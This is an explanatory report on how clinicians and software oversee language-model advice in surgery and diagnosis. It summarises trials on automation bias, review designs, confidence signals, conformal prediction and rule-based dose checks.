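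Another possible cause is the effort that checking takes. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked on a mammogram, but a doctor checking a diagnosis written in prose has to do much the same reasoning as they would to make it themselves. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped more with spotting abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis, but presents it as an untested hypothesis. Plans also vary in how hard they are to check. A pharmacist can check an antibiotic order against the allergy list in seconds, whereas a surgeon checking the proposed route to a brain tumour has to study the scans and plan the operation again.

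Researchers rarely ask people why they changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave when they reread mammograms after seeing AI output. BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting mammograms, including how suspicious a finding looks. When residents changed the category, their reasons split fairly evenly into three kinds: the AI had highlighted something they had missed, they trusted it more than their first judgement, or the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. AI can therefore make a doctor surer of an answer without drawing attention to anything new in the image.

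### What happens when a language model's advice is wrong?

Wrong advice from a language model reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points in a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested diagnosis, not surgery. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically.

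Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, then graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

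The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 11.6 points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. The first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained an error. If the whole loss came from those three, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

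Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so it cannot show whether the training helped, as Sánchez points out. Physicians without it might have done worse. The trial also compared bad advice with the model's usual advice and had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians who received bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of encouraging 72 AI-trained physicians to check more carefully.

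### Cardiac surgeons who changed their ratings

*Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experienced surgeons recognise faults in a language model's surgical reasoning. Three senior surgeons wrote 15 scenarios, with reference answers, on surgical and drug planning, the interpretation of heart and blood-pressure measurements, and complications around the time of surgery. Five models, all now several generations old, answered the scenarios: O1, O3-mini-high, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4 and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama adapted for medicine.

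Five other senior surgeons judged each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, including patient safety and the avoidance of invented facts. They then saw the reference answer and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. Leon and colleagues call the first change overacceptance, because the surgeons had approved something they later judged faulty.

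The 7.57% figure is a share of all ratings, including those of good answers, so it doesn't show what share of errors the surgeons missed. The patient safety ratings allow a closer estimate. After seeing the reference answers, the surgeons rated 49.3% of answers as failing on safety. They had changed 9.46% of all safety ratings from yes to no, so they had missed about 19% of these failures at first (9.46 ÷ 49.3). The same calculation for invented facts gives 21%. By this measure, the surgeons caught about 80% of the failures on first reading, roughly twice the rate in the gallbladder study.

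The difference may come partly from the task. Leon's surgeons had to answer a separate question about safety for every response, which would prompt them to look for hazards. They were also assessing models instead of deciding what to do next in an operation. The estimate may leave out some failures, since it counts only those the surgeons recognised by the end. Some surgeons may have been reluctant to reverse their first rating, and a reference answer might not reveal every error. The estimate may also include acceptable plans that surgeons marked down because they differed from an expert's answer.

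The surgeons also disagreed widely with one another about which answers were faulty, so the 80% estimate is rough. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.08 at first and 0.13 after they saw the reference answers.

The surgeons changed ratings from yes to no least often for O1, at 6.49% of ratings, and most often for OpenBioLLM, at 9.46%. O1 made fewer errors, so its lower rate does not show that its errors were easier to catch. In one scenario, the surgeons changed 27.2% of ratings from yes to no, while in three others they raised more ratings than they lowered. Even senior surgeons can therefore miss many errors in some scenarios, which an average catch rate would not show.

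### Does experience help?

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in an older study of mammography by Dratsch and colleagues, but did not remove it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. To build trust, they made the first ten all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by level of experience:

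| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that a junior doctor with AI was as good as a senior one. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time. Both columns show readings made with AI advice, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much accuracy fell compared with working alone.

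Wang and colleagues found automation bias at every level of expertise among clinicians who assessed knee ligament injuries with AI support, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on the effect of inexperience as inconclusive.

Experts may also rely too little on AI advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports that psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that conflicted with their opinions. This scepticism protects patients when the expert is right but leads to underreliance when the expert is wrong.

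In gallbladder surgery, less experienced surgeons may find some of the AI advice they receive hardest to check. They often perform the operation as an emergency, particularly when the gallbladder is acutely inflamed, according to *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*. They have more to gain from good advice than specialists, but they also have less knowledge to help them recognise when it is wrong.

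### Would surgeons do better in a real operation?

Experiments contain more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In Dratsch's main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in Qazi's flawed group, half of the cases contained an error. People who see frequent errors may become wary, so surgeons using a more reliable system might catch a smaller share of its mistakes. But fewer patients would be at risk. If 2% of suggestions were wrong, surgeons who caught none of the errors would accept 20 per 1,000 suggestions, compared with 61 in the earlier example.

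In Wang's knee study, clinicians were more accurate with AI even though automation bias accounted for many of their remaining errors. Forty clinicians assessed 200 cases with and without AI, and their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Leivaditis and colleagues report that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. Since 3.6% of assessments were wrong, that is about 1.6% of all assessments. The AI was helping with diagnosis, though, and a surgeon who follows bad advice during an operation may have less chance to correct it.

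Researchers also choose what kind of errors to plant. Language models make both obvious and subtle errors, so a study could overstate how often reviewers catch them by planting mostly obvious ones, or understate it by planting unusually subtle ones.

Tests that use still frames probably underestimate how well surgeons would catch errors in an operation. During surgery, they can move the camera, pull the tissue aside and see where a duct leads before accepting a suggestion. This extra information should help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones, which would raise d′. But bleeding and time pressure during a difficult dissection could distract them and cancel some of the advantage.

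The catch rate could also be lower in experiments because no real patient is at risk, so participants have weaker reasons to check a suggestion than a surgeon in an operating room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. More cautious surgeons could also reject more correct suggestions, unless they respond by examining the anatomy more closely. But participants also have a reason to be careful, because they know researchers will mark their answers, and they may be less tired than a surgeon at the end of a long shift.

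None of these studies measured how large the shifts are, so the 39.4% catch rate could be too low or too high for real operations. The true rate would greatly affect how many errors get through. If surgeons caught 80% of wrong suggestions, as Leon's surgeons roughly did, and still accepted 76.9% of correct ones, the error rate would fall from 10% of all suggestions to 2.8% of accepted ones, or about one in 36.

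## Which ways of reviewing a plan help clinicians notice errors?

A clinician can write a plan before seeing the model's, read the model's plan first, compare two separately written plans, or ask a colleague to review the result. These arrangements differ in how strongly the model's plan anchors the clinician, how much work they take and how long the patient waits. The table lists their likely effects, most of which are inferred from how each arrangement works because researchers have measured only a few.

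| Review design | Anchoring | Workload | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician decides first | The model can't influence the first plan, but the clinician may become attached to it | Full planning, then reading the model's plan | Time to write a plan, which a surgeon rarely has during an operation |
| The model advises first | Strongest pull towards the model's plan | Light if the clinician skims, close to full planning if they check everything | Short |
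| The two answers are compared | Low if both are written separately, though the comparison may favour one of them | Full planning, plus resolving each difference | Grows with the number of differences |
| A second clinician reviews | Low only if the second clinician hasn't seen the first one's verdict | Two clinicians' time | Until a colleague is free |

### Does it matter who answers first?

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, compared two orders of review: either the clinician or a customised GPT model assessed a diagnostic case first. After both assessments, the model generated a synthesis that listed where they agreed and disagreed, with a comment on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% accuracy when the model went first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75%. Both orders included the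 synthesis, so the trial can't separate the benefit of comparing answers from the benefit of having AI advice at all.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight. The model scored 90% by itself, so a clinician who copied all its answers would have scored about 90% without catching any of its errors.

When clinicians decide first, writing down their judgement makes any later change visible, but it can also anchor them to their own answer, as Barone and colleagues point out. A surgeon who has written "keyhole removal" may dismiss a correct warning about scarring from an earlier operation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which computer suggestions improved diagnosis if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Deciding first may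 therefore protect against wrong advice while reducing the benefit of good advice.

During an operation, advice may appear while the surgeon is still working out what to do. The closest test of such advice comes from family medicine. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Physicians could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

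When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those where the assistant ran unseen. Physicians evidently made many of the same mistakes on their own. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and it came from deliberately difficult cases. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

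A second clinician can catch errors that the first one missed, but may also reject correct advice that the first one accepted. Suppose two surgeons judge each suggestion independently at the acceptance rates from the gallbladder study, and either can reject it. They would both accept 36.7% of wrong suggestions (0.606 × 0.606) and 59.1% of correct ones (0.769 × 0.769). If 10% of all suggestions were wrong, 6.5% of the accepted ones would be wrong, compared with 8.1% after one review. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because two surgeons looking at the same misleading camera view are likely to make the same mistake. In radiology, using more than one reader improves accuracy but adds considerably to mental workload, according to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025).

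### A warning next to the advice

A hospital can show clinicians which recommendations look doubtful instead of asking them to check everything equally. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial published as a preprint, tested this with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

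One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received a nudge that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a confidence rating for the case with a traffic-light colour. The software set the colour by averaging three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was between that benchmark and 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light.

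Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. Every physician received both parts of the nudge or neither, so the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination made the difference. A trial with four groups (neither part, the figure alone, the light alone and both) could separate their effects.

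A benchmark figure takes almost no work to display, but it is the same for every case, so it can make a physician more cautious without helping them tell good advice from bad. The traffic light requires three models to assess every plan. An accurate light could help physicians tell the two apart, raising d′, but a green light beside a wrong plan could discourage the check that would have found the mistake.

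The 7.6-point gain is an average across cases with correct and incorrect recommendations, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that physicians caught. The lights may also work less well outside the trial, because other language models might recognise errors that researchers inserted more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, particularly if those models tend to make the same errors as ChatGPT.

### Do explanations help when the model is wrong?

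Radiologists were most accurate when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, but they rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each of them 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

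| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Agreement with correct diagnoses | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points, not statistically significant | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points, not statistically significant | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

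The ranges show agreement when the explanation was right and when it was wrong. For the ranked list, agreement means giving the top diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct answers. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after statistical adjustment for this difference, but its advantage was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. That restriction excluded many of the cases where AI advice mattered most.

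The results for wrong diagnoses come from very few cases. GPT-4 made four errors with step-by-step reasoning, five with the bare diagnosis and seven with the top diagnosis in the ranked list. These were not all the same cases, and the errors in the list may have been more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues raise another possibility, that five named diagnoses look like a complete set and discourage doctors from considering a sixth.

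A surgical planner that ranks several approaches could have the same effect, although the participants in this experiment were not choosing operations. The reasoning a model displays may also differ from how it produced its answer. As in the spine cases, a surgeon who checks an explanation still has to check the facts behind it.

### Challenging invented findings

In a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI system, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. The trial, described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient's records, and one of them could also read AMIE's completed assessment and question it in a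 chat window. Both could examine the original scans and heart tracings, whereas AMIE had only the written reports.

Cardiologists made fewer errors with AMIE's help than alone, even though AMIE's output sometimes included invented findings. Specialists who did not know which assessments had involved AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

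In one case, AMIE's output included a finding of left ventricular hypertrabeculation (excess muscle strands inside the heart's main pumping chamber) that was not in the patient's report. When the cardiologist asked about it directly, AMIE corrected the error. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, this often happened when cardiologists challenged a hallucination.

The correction depended on the cardiologist suspecting a mistake and asking about it. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they didn't notice and can't show what share they caught. A model's agreement when challenged is also weak evidence of a mistake, since it might abandon a correct statement just as readily, so checking the report itself is safer.

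An error by AMIE shows why clinicians need the original record when they review a plan. AMIE had no dates for the heart scans and treated two different measurements of pumping function as contradictory. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were correct, because the patient had received treatment between the scans. The cardiologist could not have learned this by questioning AMIE, which did not have the information.

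The cardiologists said AMIE saved them time in 50.5% of cases and caused delays in 18.7%. These figures are based on their impressions rather than measured times, and they knew when they were using AMIE. The trial also left out the conversation with the patient and the physical examination, and the assessments did not affect anyone's care.

### Approving the model's work afterwards

A physician can also review a case after the model has finished interviewing the patient. Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement, called asynchronous oversight, in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A version of AMIE took the patient's history by text without giving individual medical advice. It then wrote a note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician read the note alongside the full conversation, edited it, and either approved the message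 or requested a follow-up consultation.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a complete consultation by text. The comparison is rough because the time for full consultations came from an earlier study. Reviewing AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing notes by doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who did the same task, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

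After review, independent physicians rated the overall result favourably in 68.3% of AMIE's scenarios, compared with 35.0% when less experienced primary care physicians had done the interview and 43.3% when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had. AMIE's advantage came more from its drafts than from the review. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of its diagnoses in only four of 60 scenarios (6.7%) and reduced it in 13 (21.7%). The edits tended to improve the follow-up plans but worsen the choice of tests.

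The reviewers were still useful in ways that a diagnostic score doesn't measure. In the interviews and examples that Vedadi and colleagues examined, they consistently corrected invented facts and often added advice to seek more urgent care. In one error that would matter to a surgeon, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could find this mistake by comparing the note with the conversation, but not by judging whether the note was coherent.

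Several factors may explain why editing did so little to improve the diagnoses. AMIE's top diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of scenarios, so edits had more chances to make a diagnosis worse than to improve it. The reviewers had no special training in this task, and they and the independent raters may have disagreed about what a good note should contain. Still, although the reviewers were experienced physicians who could see the full conversation, the independent raters considered their final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's scenarios.

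### A workflow for resolving disagreement

Barone and colleagues propose a procedure for when a surgeon and a language model disagree. It has not been validated, and they say it needs testing before anyone assumes it improves care. One of their hypothetical patients is frail and has chronic kidney disease and newly diagnosed gastrointestinal cancer. Suppose the surgeon favours an operation, but the model recommends against it because it estimates a 35% risk of a serious complication within 30 days.

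1. Define the decision. The surgeon specifies the options, such as operating now, improving the patient's health first or treating the cancer without surgery. They also decide what the model may contribute. Organising the record is a less demanding task than recommending an operation. The surgeon lists the facts that are established, those that are missing and those that could change the plan.

2. Inspect the sources. The surgeon separates the facts the model took from the record from its predictions and recommendations, and opens the passages it cites. Here, the kidney result turns out to be six months old, and a newer test shows better function. The surgeon also checks whether any guideline the model cites applies to someone this frail.

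3. Check the numbers. The 35% estimate should come from a validated calculator, for a defined complication and period, and from patients similar to this one. The surgeon enters the new kidney result into the calculator instead of asking the model to adjust the figure. Suppose the risk falls to 25%. That still doesn't settle the question, because the calculator estimates what may happen after surgery and not how the patient would do without it. A risky operation can be worthwhile if the alternative is worse.

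4. Escalate if the disagreement remains and could change the treatment, its timing or a drug dose, or if essential information is unavailable. The hospital should have named the person or team responsible beforehand and set a response time that suits the urgency. In this case, the surgeon might take the question to a cancer team meeting after asking the patient whether living longer matters more to her than avoiding dependence on others. Asking the same model again doesn't count as an independent second opinion. In an emergency, the clinician goes ahead with care.

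5. Document the outcome. The surgeon marks each check as supported, contradicted, unavailable or not applicable, and records how they resolved any difference that mattered. A completed form shows that someone followed the procedure, but the plan can still be wrong.

The procedure makes a vague dispute easier to examine. It breaks down "the model is too cautious" into specific issues, such as an old test result, a missing comparison between treatments and a question for the patient. Its main weakness is that it starts only when the surgeon and the model disagree. If both rely on the outdated kidney result and agree not to operate, there is no discrepancy to investigate. Barone and colleagues recognise such shared errors as a separate problem. To catch them, hospitals would need to check the critical facts in at least some cases where everyone agrees.

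### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the model, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the authority to refuse the plan. The heart scans and AMIE's missed abdominal pain illustrate why reviewers need independent information. For a surgical plan, the reviewer should have the chart and scans and be able to speak to or examine the patient.

Reviewers need medical experience, but it may not be enough. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes had supervised other clinicians, yet their edits made its diagnoses worse overall. Reviewing a long, fluent document is a different task from diagnosing a patient, so reviewers may need to practice on plans with known errors and get feedback on the errors they miss.

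Checking also has to fit into the working day. Barone and colleagues describe a trial in which access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on patient management by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. For a clinician with 30 plans to review, that would be an extra hour. They warn that requiring clinicians to verify every sentence may be unworkable in a busy service. A hospital could instead require a full check of facts that could make the plan dangerous, such as allergies, blood thinners and the side of the operation.

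Clinicians need practical alternatives to approving a plan if they are to have the authority to refuse it. The physicians in Vedadi and colleagues' study could request a follow-up consultation, but said in interviews that the system gave them too little flexibility to escalate care or contact the patient directly. They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. A surgical reviewer should likewise be able to delay a non-urgent operation, ask for another scan or call a senior colleague. A junior doctor whose only practical choices are to sign or to hold up the operating list has much less power to refuse than the hospital's policy might suggest.

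### Can reviewers lose their skills?

Regular use of AI might weaken the skills clinicians need to review plans. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy and involves software that highlights possible growths on the screen, not a language model. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

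Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The before-and-after design can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Other changes over the same months could have contributed. A heavier workload is one possibility, since the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not adjust for. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have searched less attentively on days when the software was off. Less attentive searching would still put patients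 at risk, but it might be easier to reverse.

A surgeon who reviews a model's surgical plans critically may learn from them, while one who mostly just signs them gets less practice at planning. A hospital could find out which is happening by having its surgeons plan some cases without the model each year and comparing the quality of those plans over time.

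## Can software flag or block a doubtful plan before a clinician sees it?

Software can reliably block a plan that breaks a written rule, such as a maximum drug dose, if it has the right data. It is much worse at spotting a doubtful plan when no rule applies. The available signals measure how confident or consistent a language model's output is, but a wrong answer can also be confident and consistent. These signals can still help a hospital decide which plans clinicians should check first.

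### Four signals of doubt

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence, which software can get by prompting it to estimate how likely its plan is to be right. That estimate is also generated text, so it can be as wrong as the plan. Barone and colleagues describe a study of four model families in which stated confidence tended to be too high. They also describe MetaMedQA, a test of twelve models on medical questions, some of which had missing or unknown answers. The models answered ordinary questions well but had substantial difficulty recognising the limits of their knowledge.

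Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if it is consistent. If a model's plans are right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the software can display 70% instead. This improves calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. But if the model states 90% for nearly every plan, adjusting that number won't separate the good plans from the bad.

Software can flag a plan that contains words with a low token probability, which is the likelihood the model calculates for each word as it writes. This signal depends partly on wording. Suppose a model gives "keyhole" a probability of 45%, "laparoscopic" 45% and "open" 10%. Either of the first two words would look doubtful, even though they mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 90%. More dangerously, software can miss a harmful plan written in probable words, such as a standard dose for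 a patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug. Chen and colleagues note that engineers associate invented statements with low token probability, whereas the harm to a patient is the same however probable the words were.

Software can also ask a model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. In the study of four model families, this did better than other signals in some analyses, though the results depended on how the researchers measured agreement. Repetition exposes errors that vary between answers, but not errors that come from the record. For example, if the chart leaves out a blood thinner, every plan may leave it out too.

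Asking different models is meant to solve this problem, but it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. The traffic-light trial used a version of this approach when it averaged three models' confidence ratings.

### Withholding doubtful plans

Abstention means withholding an answer when the estimated risk of error is too high. For example, a model might write 1,000 plans, 80 of them wrong, and the software might withhold the 200 that look most doubtful.

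| | Plans | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Withheld for review | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The signal is useful because 48 of the 200 withheld plans contain errors, compared with about 16 in 200 plans chosen at random. However, the other 152 withheld plans are sound, and their patients may wait longer for care.

Even if the software halves the error rate among the plans it passes, the number of errors that reach patients also depends on what happens to the other 200 plans. If reviewers catch 39.4% of errors, as surgeons did in the gallbladder study, they miss 29 of the 48 in those plans. With the 32 in the plans that nobody reviewed, 61 of the 80 errors reach patients. Reviewing all 1,000 plans at the same catch rate would leave 48 errors but take five times as many reviews. A system can also appear more accurate simply by answering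 fewer difficult questions, so Barone and colleagues recommend measuring the workload and delay from referrals as well as the errors among answered cases.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of options instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the right surgical approach at least 90% of the time. It collects 99 past cases in which the right approach is known. For each case, the software calculates how poorly the right approach fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The software ranks these scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. For a new patient, the set includes every approach that scores at or below the cutoff.

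If the new case resembles the old ones, the score of its right approach is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with n past cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will produce larger sets. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A new hospital can break this assumption because its patients may be sicker or its notes shorter. A new model version can break it even if the patients stay the same, because the cutoff is still based on the old model's scores. In either case, the hospital needs to calculate a new cutoff from fresh cases.

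*RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how a predictor can get worse on unfamiliar inputs, though it did not use conformal prediction. In the system, a language model adjusts the settings of radiotherapy plans, and a fast predictor estimates how much each change will help. The predictor's average error was 0.216 gray (the unit of radiation dose) on settings the researchers spread across the possible range. On settings the language model chose for a full calculation, the error was 0.358 gray, about two-thirds higher. The two tests also used different patients, so the model's choices may not explain the whole increase.

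The guarantee is also an average, so results can still be poor in a small group. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of routine patients but only 45% of complex ones, and one patient in ten is complex, the overall figure is still 90%. Sets with a single option may also be wrong more than 10% of the time. If the method misses the right answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and all the misses are among 600 cases with a single option, 17% of those single answers are wrong. A hospital that wanted to skip review for single-option sets would need to measure the error rate of those sets separately.

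Conformal prediction also needs past cases with known right answers. For many surgical plans, specialists disagree about what the right answer is.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let p be the probability that a plan is wrong, d the reviewer's detection rate, H the harm avoided by catching an error and C the cost of the review, in the same units as H. A review prevents p × d × H of harm on average, so the hospital should review the plan when:

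p × d × H > C, which means p > C ÷ (H × d)

Suppose a review costs 1 unit and a missed error costs 100. At a detection rate of 39.4%, review is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 1 ÷ (100 × 0.394), or 2.5%. The 800 plans that passed in the abstention example have an average error rate of 4%, so reviewing them would be worthwhile too. If a missed error cost only 20 units, the threshold would be 12.7% and the hospital could let them through without review.

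When reviewers catch fewer errors, the threshold rises and fewer plans qualify for review. At a detection rate of 10%, a plan would need a 10% chance of being wrong before a review was worthwhile. Plans below the threshold would be no safer than before, so the hospital would do better to improve the review or stop using the model for those plans.

The rule also doesn't account for the harm done when reviewers reject good plans. In the gallbladder study, surgeons rejected 23.1% of correct suggestions. If each such rejection does 5 units of harm, the threshold in the first example rises from 2.5% to 5.3%. Putting a number on these harms takes judgement, and the estimate of p has to be well calibrated. If software reports a 1% risk for plans that are wrong 5% of the time, the rule will let through plans that someone should have checked.

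### Is a second model an independent check?

A second model is not independent if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors each checker misses. If m is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.5, both checkers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, of errors. Of the 80 errors in the abstention example, about ten would get past this pair, compared with about three if the checkers were independent. The second checker would catch only 40% of the errors that the first one missed, instead of 80%.

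A language model that checks another model's plan may miss the same errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, so an outdated recommendation can appear in the output of all of them. The two models may also receive the same incomplete chart. If the checker reads the first model's explanation, a persuasive argument for the wrong operation may steer its output as well. Using a model from another company solves only some of these problems. Giving the checker the original record without the first model's reasoning should help it find errors that the first model introduced.

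### Checks that don't rely on language

An allergy rule compares the drugs in a plan with the patient's recorded allergies. A dose rule compares the amount ordered with a maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. Neither depends on how well the plan is written, and both give the same result each time. Physical simulation calculates a plan's physical effects, such as the radiation dose to the spinal cord. Engineers can use any of these checks to block a plan that fails, much as they can limit a robot's movements.

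These checks fail for different reasons than a language model does, so they make a better second check than another model would. They can still fail together with the model if both rely on the same wrong data. For example, an allergy rule won't block penicillin if nobody recorded the allergy. A rule also covers only the problem its designers had in mind. A dose limit can stop a tenfold overdose but doesn't check whether the patient needs the drug, and no simple calculation can settle whether a frail patient should have an operation.

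Calculation is especially useful for checking the size of a proposed change. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) points out that an adjustment to a radiotherapy plan can look right as text but be too aggressive or too cautious to work. The system's checking agent therefore uses predefined software functions to check whether a plan breaks any dose limits.

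### How a radiotherapy agent uses calculated dose

Radiotherapy planning combines a language model, a physical calculation and a clinician's approval. The plan must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing nearby organs, and these goals often conflict. SAGE, a planning agent from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, works with the hospital's planning software in a loop:

1. Clinicians outline the target and the organs on a scan, prescribe a dose and set limits for the organs.
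2. The language model assigns each goal a priority.
3. The planning software finds beam settings that suit those priorities and calculates the dose they would deliver.
4. A program compares the dose with each goal and returns the results to the model, which changes the priorities.
5. The loop stops after a fixed number of attempts, or earlier in some versions if every goal passes. A medical physicist then accepts the plan or sends it back.

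This is a closed loop, but its measurement is a calculated dose, which can't show that someone outlined the wrong organ or that the patient's anatomy has changed since the scan.

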